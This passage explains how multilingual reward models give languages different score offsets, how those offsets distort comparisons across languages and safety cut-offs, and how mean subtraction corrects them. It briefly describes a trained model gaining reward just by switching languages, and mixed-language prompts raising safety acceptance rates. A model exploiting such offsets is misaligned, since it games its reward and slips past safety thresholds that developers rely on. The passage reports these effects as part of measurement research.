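Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81, although Indonesian was a clear exception. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same tendency.

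Models also gave higher scores in languages whose text was harder for them to predict, but this didn't fully explain the differences between languages. Translation may account for some of the differences, because Yang found that translators tend to repair the faults in worse answers, and Zhou and colleagues scored the worse answers.

Accuracy within a language can't reveal such an offset. If a reward model adds a constant h to every Hindi score, the difference between two Hindi answers is

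(r(p, a) + h) − (r(p, b) + h) = r(p, a) − r(p, b)

The constant cancels, so the ranking and the measured accuracy stay the same. It also cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, so buying more Hindi pairs does not directly train the model to remove it.

The offset does no harm when a developer only compares answers to the same prompt in the same language, as in best-of-n or *CROCO*'s method of choosing pairs. It matters when scores are compared across languages. A developer who used average reward scores to find weak languages would conclude that Hindi was doing better than English, and might cut the Hindi budget. In reinforcement learning, a model that can choose its language might earn a higher reward just by switching languages.

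A single cut-off for acceptable answers is also stricter in some languages than in others. On safety prompts, one Skywork model was 93% accurate in English and 87% accurate in Ukrainian. Although the answers had the same content in both languages, 23% passed the cut-off in English and 67% in Ukrainian. One answer that accepted a loaded claim about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

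Correcting the offset needs parallel text but no new human judgements. The developer scores the same answers in every language and subtracts each language's average from its scores. Zhou and colleagues found that this reduced the difference in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. Part of the remaining difference arises because scores vary more in some languages than in others.

The correction also requires knowing each text's language. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Applying the English cut-off to the mixed text raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%.
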